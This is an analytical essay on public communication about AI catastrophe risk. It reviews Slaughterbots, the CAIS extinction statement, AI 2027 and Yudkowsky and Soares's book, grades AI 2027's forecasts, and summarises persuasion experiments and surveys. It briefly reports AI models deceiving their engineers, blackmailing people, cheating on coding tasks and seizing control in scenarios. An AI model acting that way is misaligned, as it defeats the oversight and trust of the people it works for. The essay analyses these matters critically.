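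Millions of people watched the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, about small autonomous killer drones, within weeks of its release. The most careful criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studied autonomous weapons at a Washington think tank. In *IEEE Spectrum* that December, he largely accepted the drone itself but disputed four of the film's other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones for mass killing, that nobody would find a defence, that states could not keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists could manage large coordinated attacks. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and two colleagues defended the film in the same magazine a month later.

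The dispute over *Slaughterbots* was more useful than the one over *The Terminator* because *Slaughterbots* was specific enough for an expert to say which parts he doubted. Its effect on governments is unclear. The Geneva talks had still produced no treaty eight years later, but several of the participating states were developing autonomous weapons and had reasons to resist a treaty regardless of what their diplomats thought of the film.

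### One sentence in May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, tried the opposite approach on 30 May 2023, when it published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

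The sentence mentions no machine, plot or date, so critics had nothing to mock as science fiction. It relies on the signatures and on two comparisons that everybody understands. But it doesn't explain how AI could kill everyone, so readers who wonder about that have to trust the people who signed.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful effort of its kind at capturing public and media attention, but they also found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. People can believe a statement without looking it up, but if this one had set off a wave of public concern, the search figures ought to show some trace of it.

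The statement's effect on governments is harder to judge. In June 2023 the British government announced an international summit on AI safety and held it at Bletchley Park that November. But the statement had appeared only about a week before the announcement, and ministers had already been hearing a lot about ChatGPT for months. Since then, the statement has been used most clearly as a credential. The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Apple Books opens by mentioning that hundreds of AI luminaries had signed it.

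### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) returned to using a story. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain as its models take over more and more AI research. Chinese spies steal the company's secrets, its engineers notice that their models have started deceiving them, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The forecasters spent nearly a year refining their predictions, then brought in the blogger Scott Alexander to help turn them into a narrative.

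Kevin Roose described the project in a New York Times column, which also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Kokotajlo wrote four milestones on a whiteboard for him: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027, a superintelligent AI researcher around the end of that year, and superintelligence in general soon afterwards. Roose found this fantastical, since the AI tools of the day could barely order a burrito. He also worried that telling a forecast as a drama could turn measured scenarios into apocalyptic fantasy, and that writers might leave out boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well, to hold readers' attention. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told Roose the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose still thought the exercise was worth doing.

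*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response on MIRI's website, calls AI 2027 "a really impressive scenario/forecast", and its writer had been telling lots of people to read the scenario. The response also argues for planning in case AI progress is slow.

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast. The Times columnist Douthat, who also interviewed Kokotajlo and introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse", said the report gave him about two hours of dark thoughts about the future. He had plainly understood the story and felt its force, but then tariffs, the new pope and his children needed his attention, and he set it aside.

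The paper's most prominent reader was the US vice president, J. D. Vance. In an interview quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, he told Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause development if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue. Some people who worry about AI were delighted that he had not dismissed a pause. Others concluded that he had read a story about machines escaping control and taken it as one about beating China, and his answer fits both interpretations. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that summer, favoured faster development.

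Kokotajlo and his co-writers insisted that *AI 2027* was a forecast and made no recommendations. Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a path to delaying superintelligence. According to a podcast listing from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo will explain why he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

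Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, relies on invented examples more than any of the works before it. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable. In one, alien birds argue over the correct number of stones in a nest. The lesson, much like that of the paperclips, is that a goal that seems obviously right to one kind of mind can look pointless to another. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable that takes over the world.

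Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well. A forum post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, recorded it at seventh and eighth place on two of the newspaper's nonfiction lists, and The New Yorker and The Guardian put it among their best books of the year. Readers disagreed sharply about its parables. In a Washington Post review, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron wrote that they "sometimes read like gibberish, talking both down and up to the reader". A longer extract in Book Marks' *5 reviews you need to read this week* (2025) includes her complaint that the book passes over other reasons to oppose AI, such as job loss and racism. The actor Stephen Fry praises the pair's "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable" on Penguin's page for the book, though publishers print only favourable blurbs.

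Transformer's *Book Review* is more useful on this point because the reviewer wanted the book to succeed. The reviewer found the parables often effective but "needlessly self-referential", and thought the fantasy-novel flourishes made the writers seem less competent just when they were asking for drastic laws. The reviewer preferred some of the shorter comparisons, and admired one in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The reviewer was less convinced by the analogy to human superiority over animals, and wondered why people keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species.

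Other critics objected that the book used stories in place of evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called it "a daisy chain of thought experiments". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) found that the chapter on why AI would have alien goals contained a dialogue of about 800 words between two extraterrestrials and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real systems. They also criticized an analogy in which people try to enslave young dragons and how quickly the dragons grow up makes little difference. They pointed out that because dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them safer.

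Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the matter because they run a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics think this work will destroy the world. But Transformer, which shares many of the book's worries, made nearly the same complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares had used too little of the growing evidence that those worries were coming true. The book's online appendix does include real cases, such as models that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied that these failings look distinctly human, which fits poorly with a theory that AI minds are alien.

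Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of "examples that don't quite make sense", but her main objection was to the Sable story's premise that AI goes from below human ability to far above it very quickly, so that people get only one chance to make it safe. She counted two sentences on this in the introduction and found no defence of it. If progress is more gradual, people can learn from weaker systems, and the conclusion that failure is nearly certain no longer follows. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of her essay by denying that his arguments depend on a fast rise, but she was not convinced. *Contra Collier on IABIED* compared her review unfavourably with those of other critics, who it said had found fault without losing sight of the big picture.

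Readers can accept a story's premise without questioning it, because they go along with the rules of a plot to find out what happens. Someone who finishes the Sable chapters frightened may not realise that the speed was an assumption.

Two reviewers described how the book affected their opinions. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* says its writer moved towards worrying about extinction but was definitely not convinced. The reviewer was impressed partly by the messengers, who seemed sincere and were proposing something that would cost technology companies money. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes a reviewer who disliked the book, then became more worried after reading about an experiment. In it, AI models made positive judgments about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time once they had been told that positive judgments would bring "punishment". The reviewer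 added that "my judgment stands" on the prose. Both people chose to write reviews, so we can't tell from them how common either reaction was.

### The price of detail

*AI 2027* and the Sable story both gain force from detail, which can make a story seem more likely even though adding details cannot make it more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes this problem. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and its average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and its average was 0.47%.

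The second figure cannot be higher than the first if the groups are reasoning consistently, because every future that contains both an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension. The invasion made the story feel more likely because it supplied a cause, even though it added another event that had to happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

To calculate how likely a listener should find a scenario like *AI 2027*, we can take Kokotajlo's four milestones and add a fifth step, in which the superintelligence escapes human control. Suppose the listener thinks each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, a figure invented for illustration.

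- Superhuman coder: 80%
- and then a superhuman AI researcher: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- and then a superintelligent AI researcher: 51%
- and then superintelligence in general: 41%
- and then loss of control: 33%

A reader who thinks each of a story's five steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it, should give the whole story about a 33% chance of coming true. Adding a theft by Chinese spies, also at 80%, lowers that to 26%, though it may well make the story more gripping.

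When estimating the probability of a chain of events, it is easy to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. *What are the odds?* (2025), a philosophical paper on AI existential risk, discusses an argument in which humanity has four layers of protection: AI stops improving for technical reasons, society halts it, developers align it with human interests, or people manage to oversee it. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If one weakness would make several layers fail together, the later probabilities should be high. Yudkowsky has long warned critics about neglecting this. Someone who splits a prediction into enough steps, and gives each a modest probability that ignores the steps before it, can make almost any prediction look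 very unlikely.

The 33% also applies to only one scenario. Loss of control may happen in other ways, such as without a superhuman coder or over twenty years, and an estimate of the overall risk has to include them. So the calculation is a good reason to doubt a scenario as told, but not to dismiss the danger it illustrates.

Detail may not always make an AI story more believable. Tversky and Kahneman's example added an event that forecasters in 1982 could easily picture. Nanotechnology and research that speeds itself up are much stranger to most people, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public. Such details might lower a listener's estimate of the story's probability because they seem strange, even if the listener doesn't consider that each added event makes the whole story less likely.

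The scenario writers know they are describing one of many possible futures. They argue that claims about the future are usually "frustratingly vague", while a concrete story can be compared with what happens and the forecast adjusted to be faster or slower. This answers the criticism Barnett and colleagues made of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to win by some means nobody has thought of and so give readers few dates to check.

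A year after AI 2027 was published, FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had contributed to it, observed that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many of its details were right or how close they came. The story also had to be set in some year, and readers took the year in the title as the prediction. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year at the time of publication, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later.

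### How the dated predictions stood by late 2026

The scenario's team marked its own work in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were on pace. The numerical ones had come true at about 65% of the predicted speed. Some of the results:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | Best score 74.5% |
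| Leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Valuations of $500 billion in June | OpenAI got there by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents can order a burrito but struggle to find users | Roughly correct |
| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Doubtful, since the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" |

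The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% speed, the rapid rise to superintelligence that the story places in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expected it somewhat later than that because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. An outsider has also built a public tracker, described in *AI 2027 Tracker*, that gives each prediction a page with evidence for and against it.

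FutureSearch reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier by about a year and a half. One reason was that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders noted that company valuations, which had been growing at 44% of the predicted speed, were now about on trend, and that revenue was further ahead than before. The team's summer forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved only slightly earlier.

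Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the large revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Under their own most aggressive model, less than three months old, the chance of this had been below 4%. They now all expected an AI researcher better than the best human teams to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

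The February figure averages over many quantities, while the November figure covers only how much AI accelerates AI research, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. But that acceleration drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so it matters more to the story than a company's valuation does. Newspapers took notice again, and on 19 November *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

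In the worked example, once a step has happened, the listener no longer multiplies by its probability. If the superhuman coder arrives, the listener's overall estimate rises from 33% to 41%, and if the superhuman researcher follows, it rises to 51%. The probability of the last step stays at 80%, because a correct forecast about coding or revenue is very little evidence about whether an AI would turn on the people who made it.

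Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the critics who had called the book's stories unfalsifiable, discussed this on a podcast in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a debate and was surprised at how much they agreed. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought this was likely enough that the world needed a plan. They still disagreed about how such AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that present ones are mostly nice.

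## Whether stories of AI catastrophe change what the public believes

Researchers and campaigners have tested how stories of AI catastrophe affect the wider public, which book reviews can't show. They recruited people, gave them something to read or watch, and compared their answers with earlier ones or with those of a control group. People usually came away somewhat more worried. It has been harder to work out which part of the material worried them, whether the worry lasted, and whether participants who reported more worry felt it or were being polite.

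### A blog experiment from 2016

Scott Alexander ran one of the earliest tests, nine years before he helped write *AI 2027*. He had drafted an introduction to AI risk and wanted to know whether it was better than the existing ones, so he recruited readers of his blog. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he said he especially wanted people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016), he used the last digit of each participant's birth date to assign them one of four essays about AI risk or, as a placebo, an essay on whether we live in a computer simulation. He removed the writers' names from the essays, and 70% of participants said they finished theirs.

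More than 3,600 people took part, and their average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the four AI essays ended up more concerned than the placebo group, but the differences among the four essays were not statistically significant. About 2,300 participants answered again a month later, and by then roughly a third of the increase had disappeared. Alexander had hoped to learn what makes an essay persuasive, but he could conclude little from such similar results.

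He also asked about individual steps in the argument. Before reading, participants on average rated the chance that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile at 6.4 out of 10. They were more doubtful that anyone would invent human-level AI before 2100 (5.7) and that such an AI would become superintelligent within a year (4.8). Reading raised those two ratings only to 5.9 and 5.2. The paperclip story doesn't address these two steps, because it is about a hostile machine, which readers already found fairly plausible.

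The participants were an unusual audience, since only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk and most liked Alexander's writing enough to read his blog. One commenter suspected that some had agreed with the essays out of politeness, and wondered whether the result would replicate if somebody "less beloved" ran the study. Alexander had asked only half the participants for their opinion beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise, and both halves gave similar answers after reading. People therefore probably didn't raise their answers deliberately to please him, but they may still have been more willing to agree because it was his experiment.

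Two participants who commented on the experiment had very different reactions to the paperclip story. One of the four essays, by Lyle Cantor, told the story, supposed that the reader would expect an intelligent machine to see that paperclips are a stupid goal, and asked, "But why do you think that?" One participant stopped reading there because she didn't think that. She had grown up on science fiction, already assumed that an alien mind would be alien, and felt patronised. The other found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine that wants to convert the universe into paperclips intelligent at all, and saw little in the assigned essay to change that view.

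Cantor told his critics that he saw the orthogonality thesis as the main obstacle to persuading people and had assumed that most readers would reject it. His essay lost more of its effect over the month than the others did, but this is weak evidence against the paperclip story. Alexander attributed the drop to noise, and the essay was also much shorter than the others and written in an academic style that several commenters disliked.

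### Articles and videos from the press

Alexander's essays were long, and most people who hear about AI catastrophe do so through the news. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, therefore tested published news articles and videos. In its first study, in December 2022, ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults each read or watched one item. Before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and about 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

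The study had no control group, which matters a great deal with this design. Someone who has just read that AI might wipe out humanity will probably think of AI when asked to list things that might do so, even if the article was unconvincing. The list therefore measures short-term memory as well as belief. This objection applies less to the estimates, but participants could easily guess which way the researchers expected the estimates to move.

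The Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans, assigning 50 people to each of seven items. One item was the TIME article in which Yudkowsky argued that if somebody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. Another was a TIME article by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Otto Barten, the Observatory's director.

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction from AI | Rise in concern (0 to 10) | Participants who trusted the outlet |
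|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| The Economist | About 8 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| Fox News, video | About 8 points | 0.7 | 62% |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| Fox News, article | About 4 points | 0.9 | 55% |

Yudkowsky's extremely blunt article raised estimates more than any other item, but it did not raise concern more than the other TIME article. So some readers may have adopted Yudkowsky's higher number without becoming any more worried.

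The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets are more persuasive. The figures for concern fit this, since both Fox News items did worst. The estimates fit it less well, because two articles in the same magazine differed by seven points and the Fox video did as well as The Economist. In groups of 50, a few people who answer 90% can shift the average by several points, and the Observatory noticed that the median had moved much less than the mean for some items. The articles also differed in length, argument and speaker. To isolate the effect of trust, a study would have to show people the same article under different mastheads.

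A famous speaker may matter less than campaigners assume. In the first study, a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking did especially well, and a reader on the forum where Otto, Lara and colleagues presented the results thought Hawking's reputation might explain it. Another reader disagreed, because a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had produced unremarkable results and most of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who spoke very well.

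### Which explanations people find convincing

The press items mixed several arguments, so nobody could tell which ones had persuaded people. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an attempt to test arguments separately. Two people at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran what they call a casual little survey of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

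In the main round, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control: people using new power to bring about a future that others would hate, dangerous tools, and change that comes too fast to manage. Arguments about AI as a rival came next, such as the comparison with a second intelligent species or the claim that capable agents might have bad goals, which is the paperclip argument stated without the paperclip example. "Black boxes", the argument that nobody understands how these systems work, was among the weakest.

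This ranking suggests that people find a danger easier to believe when they already know how part of it works. But with about 45 people per argument and such small changes in belief, the order could easily change if the study were repeated.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who worry about extinction constantly cite experts in public, as the one-sentence statement of May 2023 did. But one reader of the results noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate, so the argument may have failed because people believed it. A speaker who cites experts to an audience like this might do better to say that they are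 worried than to give the number.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but said only that AI might contribute substantially to the production of music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Perhaps they agreed that AI would produce a lot of music and rated that claim. Either way, people may call an argument compelling without changing their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five but lowered his or her estimate from 26% to zero.

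Showing participants counterarguments reversed the direction of persuasion. In a small first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Most of the other experiments presented only one side, but someone who hears a warning about AI on television will often hear a critic straight afterwards. The one-sided experiments may therefore overstate the effect of public warnings.

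Another way to find out what convinces people is to ask those who remain unconvinced. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* did so in 2023 with the statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had published that May. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recruited 1,101 Americans and analysed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Some gave more than one reason:

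- Other problems matter more: 36%
- AI will not cause extinction: 23.4%
- AI is not a threat yet: 21.6%
- People will keep AI under control: 8.8%
- AI has benefits: 8.8%
- AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings: 5%
- The fear comes from science fiction: 2.9%

Only about ten of these people said that talk of extinction sounds like a film, which is a common worry among campaigners. However, the statement contains no story, and a text about paperclips or a robot army might have drawn that complaint more often. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war annoyed people far more. "It's not nuclear war bad," one participant wrote. Rethink Priorities warns that people may give a reason that occurred to them only after they had decided, so answering the objection might not change their minds.

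The answer "not yet" has probably become somewhat less convincing since 2023, when one participant pointed out that Siri could not reliably take down a text message. The answer "other problems matter more" does not depend on what AI can do, and it fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, where existential risk came last.

### Fear, hope and credibility

Speakers also have to decide how frightening to be. An Oxford master's student, who posted the results on a forum as Johanna, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing about AI, and each of the others read a different article. All three articles explained that very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

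The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. Participants also found that article less credible, which limited its effect. It had its clearest advantage when Johanna asked about a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences among the three were not significant. Its readers were more inclined to think regulation would work.

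These results make sense together, because a frightened person who sees no remedy may want everything to stop, while someone who has read about a remedy may support it. But the study used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the results. Johanna also acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of the findings are probably due to chance.

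Fear made the article only somewhat less credible, and an experiment on exaggeration in the news suggests something similar. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans each watched one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or AI in finance, some neutral and some full of hype. The amount of hype had little direct effect on how credible they found scientists. This is only mild reassurance for people who want to talk about extinction, because predicting the end of humanity is a much bigger claim than exaggerating the future of self-driving cars.

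Researchers at Georgia State University ran the largest framing experiment on AI risk in general, surveying 3,165 Americans in May 2024 with a sample matched to the census. Some participants read a mock news article about the risks of AI, some read one about its benefits, and a control group read only a definition. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.8 points, while the article about benefits raised them by half as much. The article about risks also reduced support for further development of AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21.

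The study is much better designed than the earlier ones, with random assignment, a control group and plenty of people. It shows that an ordinary news article can lower people's opinion of AI a good deal, at least for a few minutes. But the article was mostly about errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write, all combined in one text, so we can't tell whether a story about extinction would have the same effect.

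### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Critics of warnings about AI often suspect that films have already frightened the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this for autonomous weapons in 2018 and summarised the results on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about murderous robots, and what they thought of weapons that choose their own targets. Half the participants answered the film questions first, so that science fiction would be on their minds. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions referred to "killer robots" or used a neutral term.

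Neither change made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if the film questions came first. But they had not been assigned to watch those films, and people who seek out stories about dangerous machines may already differ from others. Most participants who explained their opposition gave moral or tactical reasons and did not mention films.

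In an earlier analysis, Carpenter had found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for a ban either, though it seemed to affect how much the media covered the campaign. So a dramatic label can be worth using for attention even if it persuades nobody. However, a short phrase is a much weaker test of whether stories change beliefs than a full-length film like *The Terminator*.

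Communication researchers at Georgia State found a similarly small effect in an experiment published in 2021. They showed some Americans a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" and others a hopeful sentence, and paired some of the sentences with pictures of real assistants, real robots or frightening AIs from films. Among people who read no such sentence, 58% supported the development of AI, compared with 55% of those who read the warning. The researchers suspected that a single sentence was too short to change many minds.

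Stories may have effects that nobody intends. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, none specifically about AI. Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They did not reduce trust in politics or people's sense that they could influence it, although critics of the genre had expected both. This is some evidence that a bleak story won't make listeners give up, but campaigners have reason to be careful about what kind of resistance their stories glorify.

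### Studies from 2026

Most of this research is older than the AI systems people now use. A more recent test took place on 11 March 2026 at Harvard, where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

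The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. Participants chose from ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so moving to the next range raised the median by 20 points even if the people in the middle barely changed their minds. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of participants raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and 61% chose the same range twice.

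The audience had come on a weekday evening to hear about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares, who were measuring the success of their own event, acknowledge that people who have just listened to someone argue for a danger for an hour may feel some pressure to report a higher risk, even anonymously.

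Of the 15 people in the Harvard audience who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. If newcomers are easier to persuade, surveys of people who already follow the debate will underestimate how persuasive a good talk can be. Alexander looked for the same pattern in 2016 and found only a hint of it. People with little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly a bigger change than everyone else's. The Harvard audience also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might feel they had known very little.

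Estimates went up at the event even though Kestin raised objections throughout, so the reversal that AI Impacts found did not occur there. This is perhaps because Soares was there to answer the objections, while AI Impacts had left its counterarguments unanswered.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", changes how people see AI. They found little or no effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group a packet they called "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons.

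The 97 people in this group came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if people's views of AI's social effect had changed than if they had not. The equivalent figure for safety testing was about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people had changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

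The packet clearly made people think worse of AI, but it did not clearly convince them that humans could lose control of it, a danger that worries many of the people who write such texts. The group may have been too small to reveal a modest change. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, which makes those comparisons less exact. The question about society was identical both times, so its result is the firmest. They kept only people who passed a reading test, so casual readers might respond less.

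If stories have trouble convincing people of a particular danger, it might help to set them in the listener's own life. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* with two subjects unrelated to AI risk: cuts in science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894). An AI system asked some participants about their circumstances, then helped them write about how the event would affect them. Others read a story by experts or wrote with the system about something irrelevant.

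Participants who wrote about their own lives felt closer to the risk than those who read the expert story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A difference of that size means that the average person in the writing group felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the story. Writing also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert story, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that science funding is the more polarising subject, but they also measured opinions differently in the two experiments. The expert stories were personal too, and they described different events from the ones participants wrote about. The one about science funding described a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, while participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist.

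A speaker who asks listeners to imagine a danger happening to them can therefore expect them to feel closer to it, but not necessarily to want anything done about it. Nobody seems to have tried this method with a loss of control over AI. That would be a hard case, because it is much less obvious what an ordinary day would look like if it happened.

How researchers ask about change also affects how much of it they find. At Harvard and in the AI Impacts survey, more than 60% of people gave the same estimate twice. Wilson, who wants the AI safety movement to do more public outreach, ran a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on an explainer. It used an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and must hire adults to run it but can't tell which are honest. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic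 risks, 21% of them "much more". The analogy may well be good, since it replaces a strange machine with a familiar problem of trust. But participants judged their own change straight after reading, and it is easy to say yes to such a question.

### How many people think of AI without a prompt

Experiments measure how one text affects its readers in one sitting. Surveys that repeat the same question over several years can show whether the idea of AI catastrophe has reached people who never took part in an experiment. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction. It counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers anywhere in the list. It treats "technology" as too vague to count.

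| Survey | Americans who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Second half of 2026 | 34% |

The increase in 2026 is the steepest since the months after ChatGPT appeared. The Observatory tentatively attributes it to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer", when the media reported heavily on AI systems that had got out of hand. The figure rose by only three points between April 2023 and April 2024, although the extinction statement, with its famous signatories, came out then. *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were both published before the December 2025 survey, so they may have contributed to the nine-point rise it recorded, but so may much other news.

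The Observatory itself doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. Some of the 300 people it surveyed clearly didn't take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its users are typically not representative in age or education, and the respondents may have answered more surveys about AI than most people. These problems affect the figure more than the trend, because the method has stayed the same.

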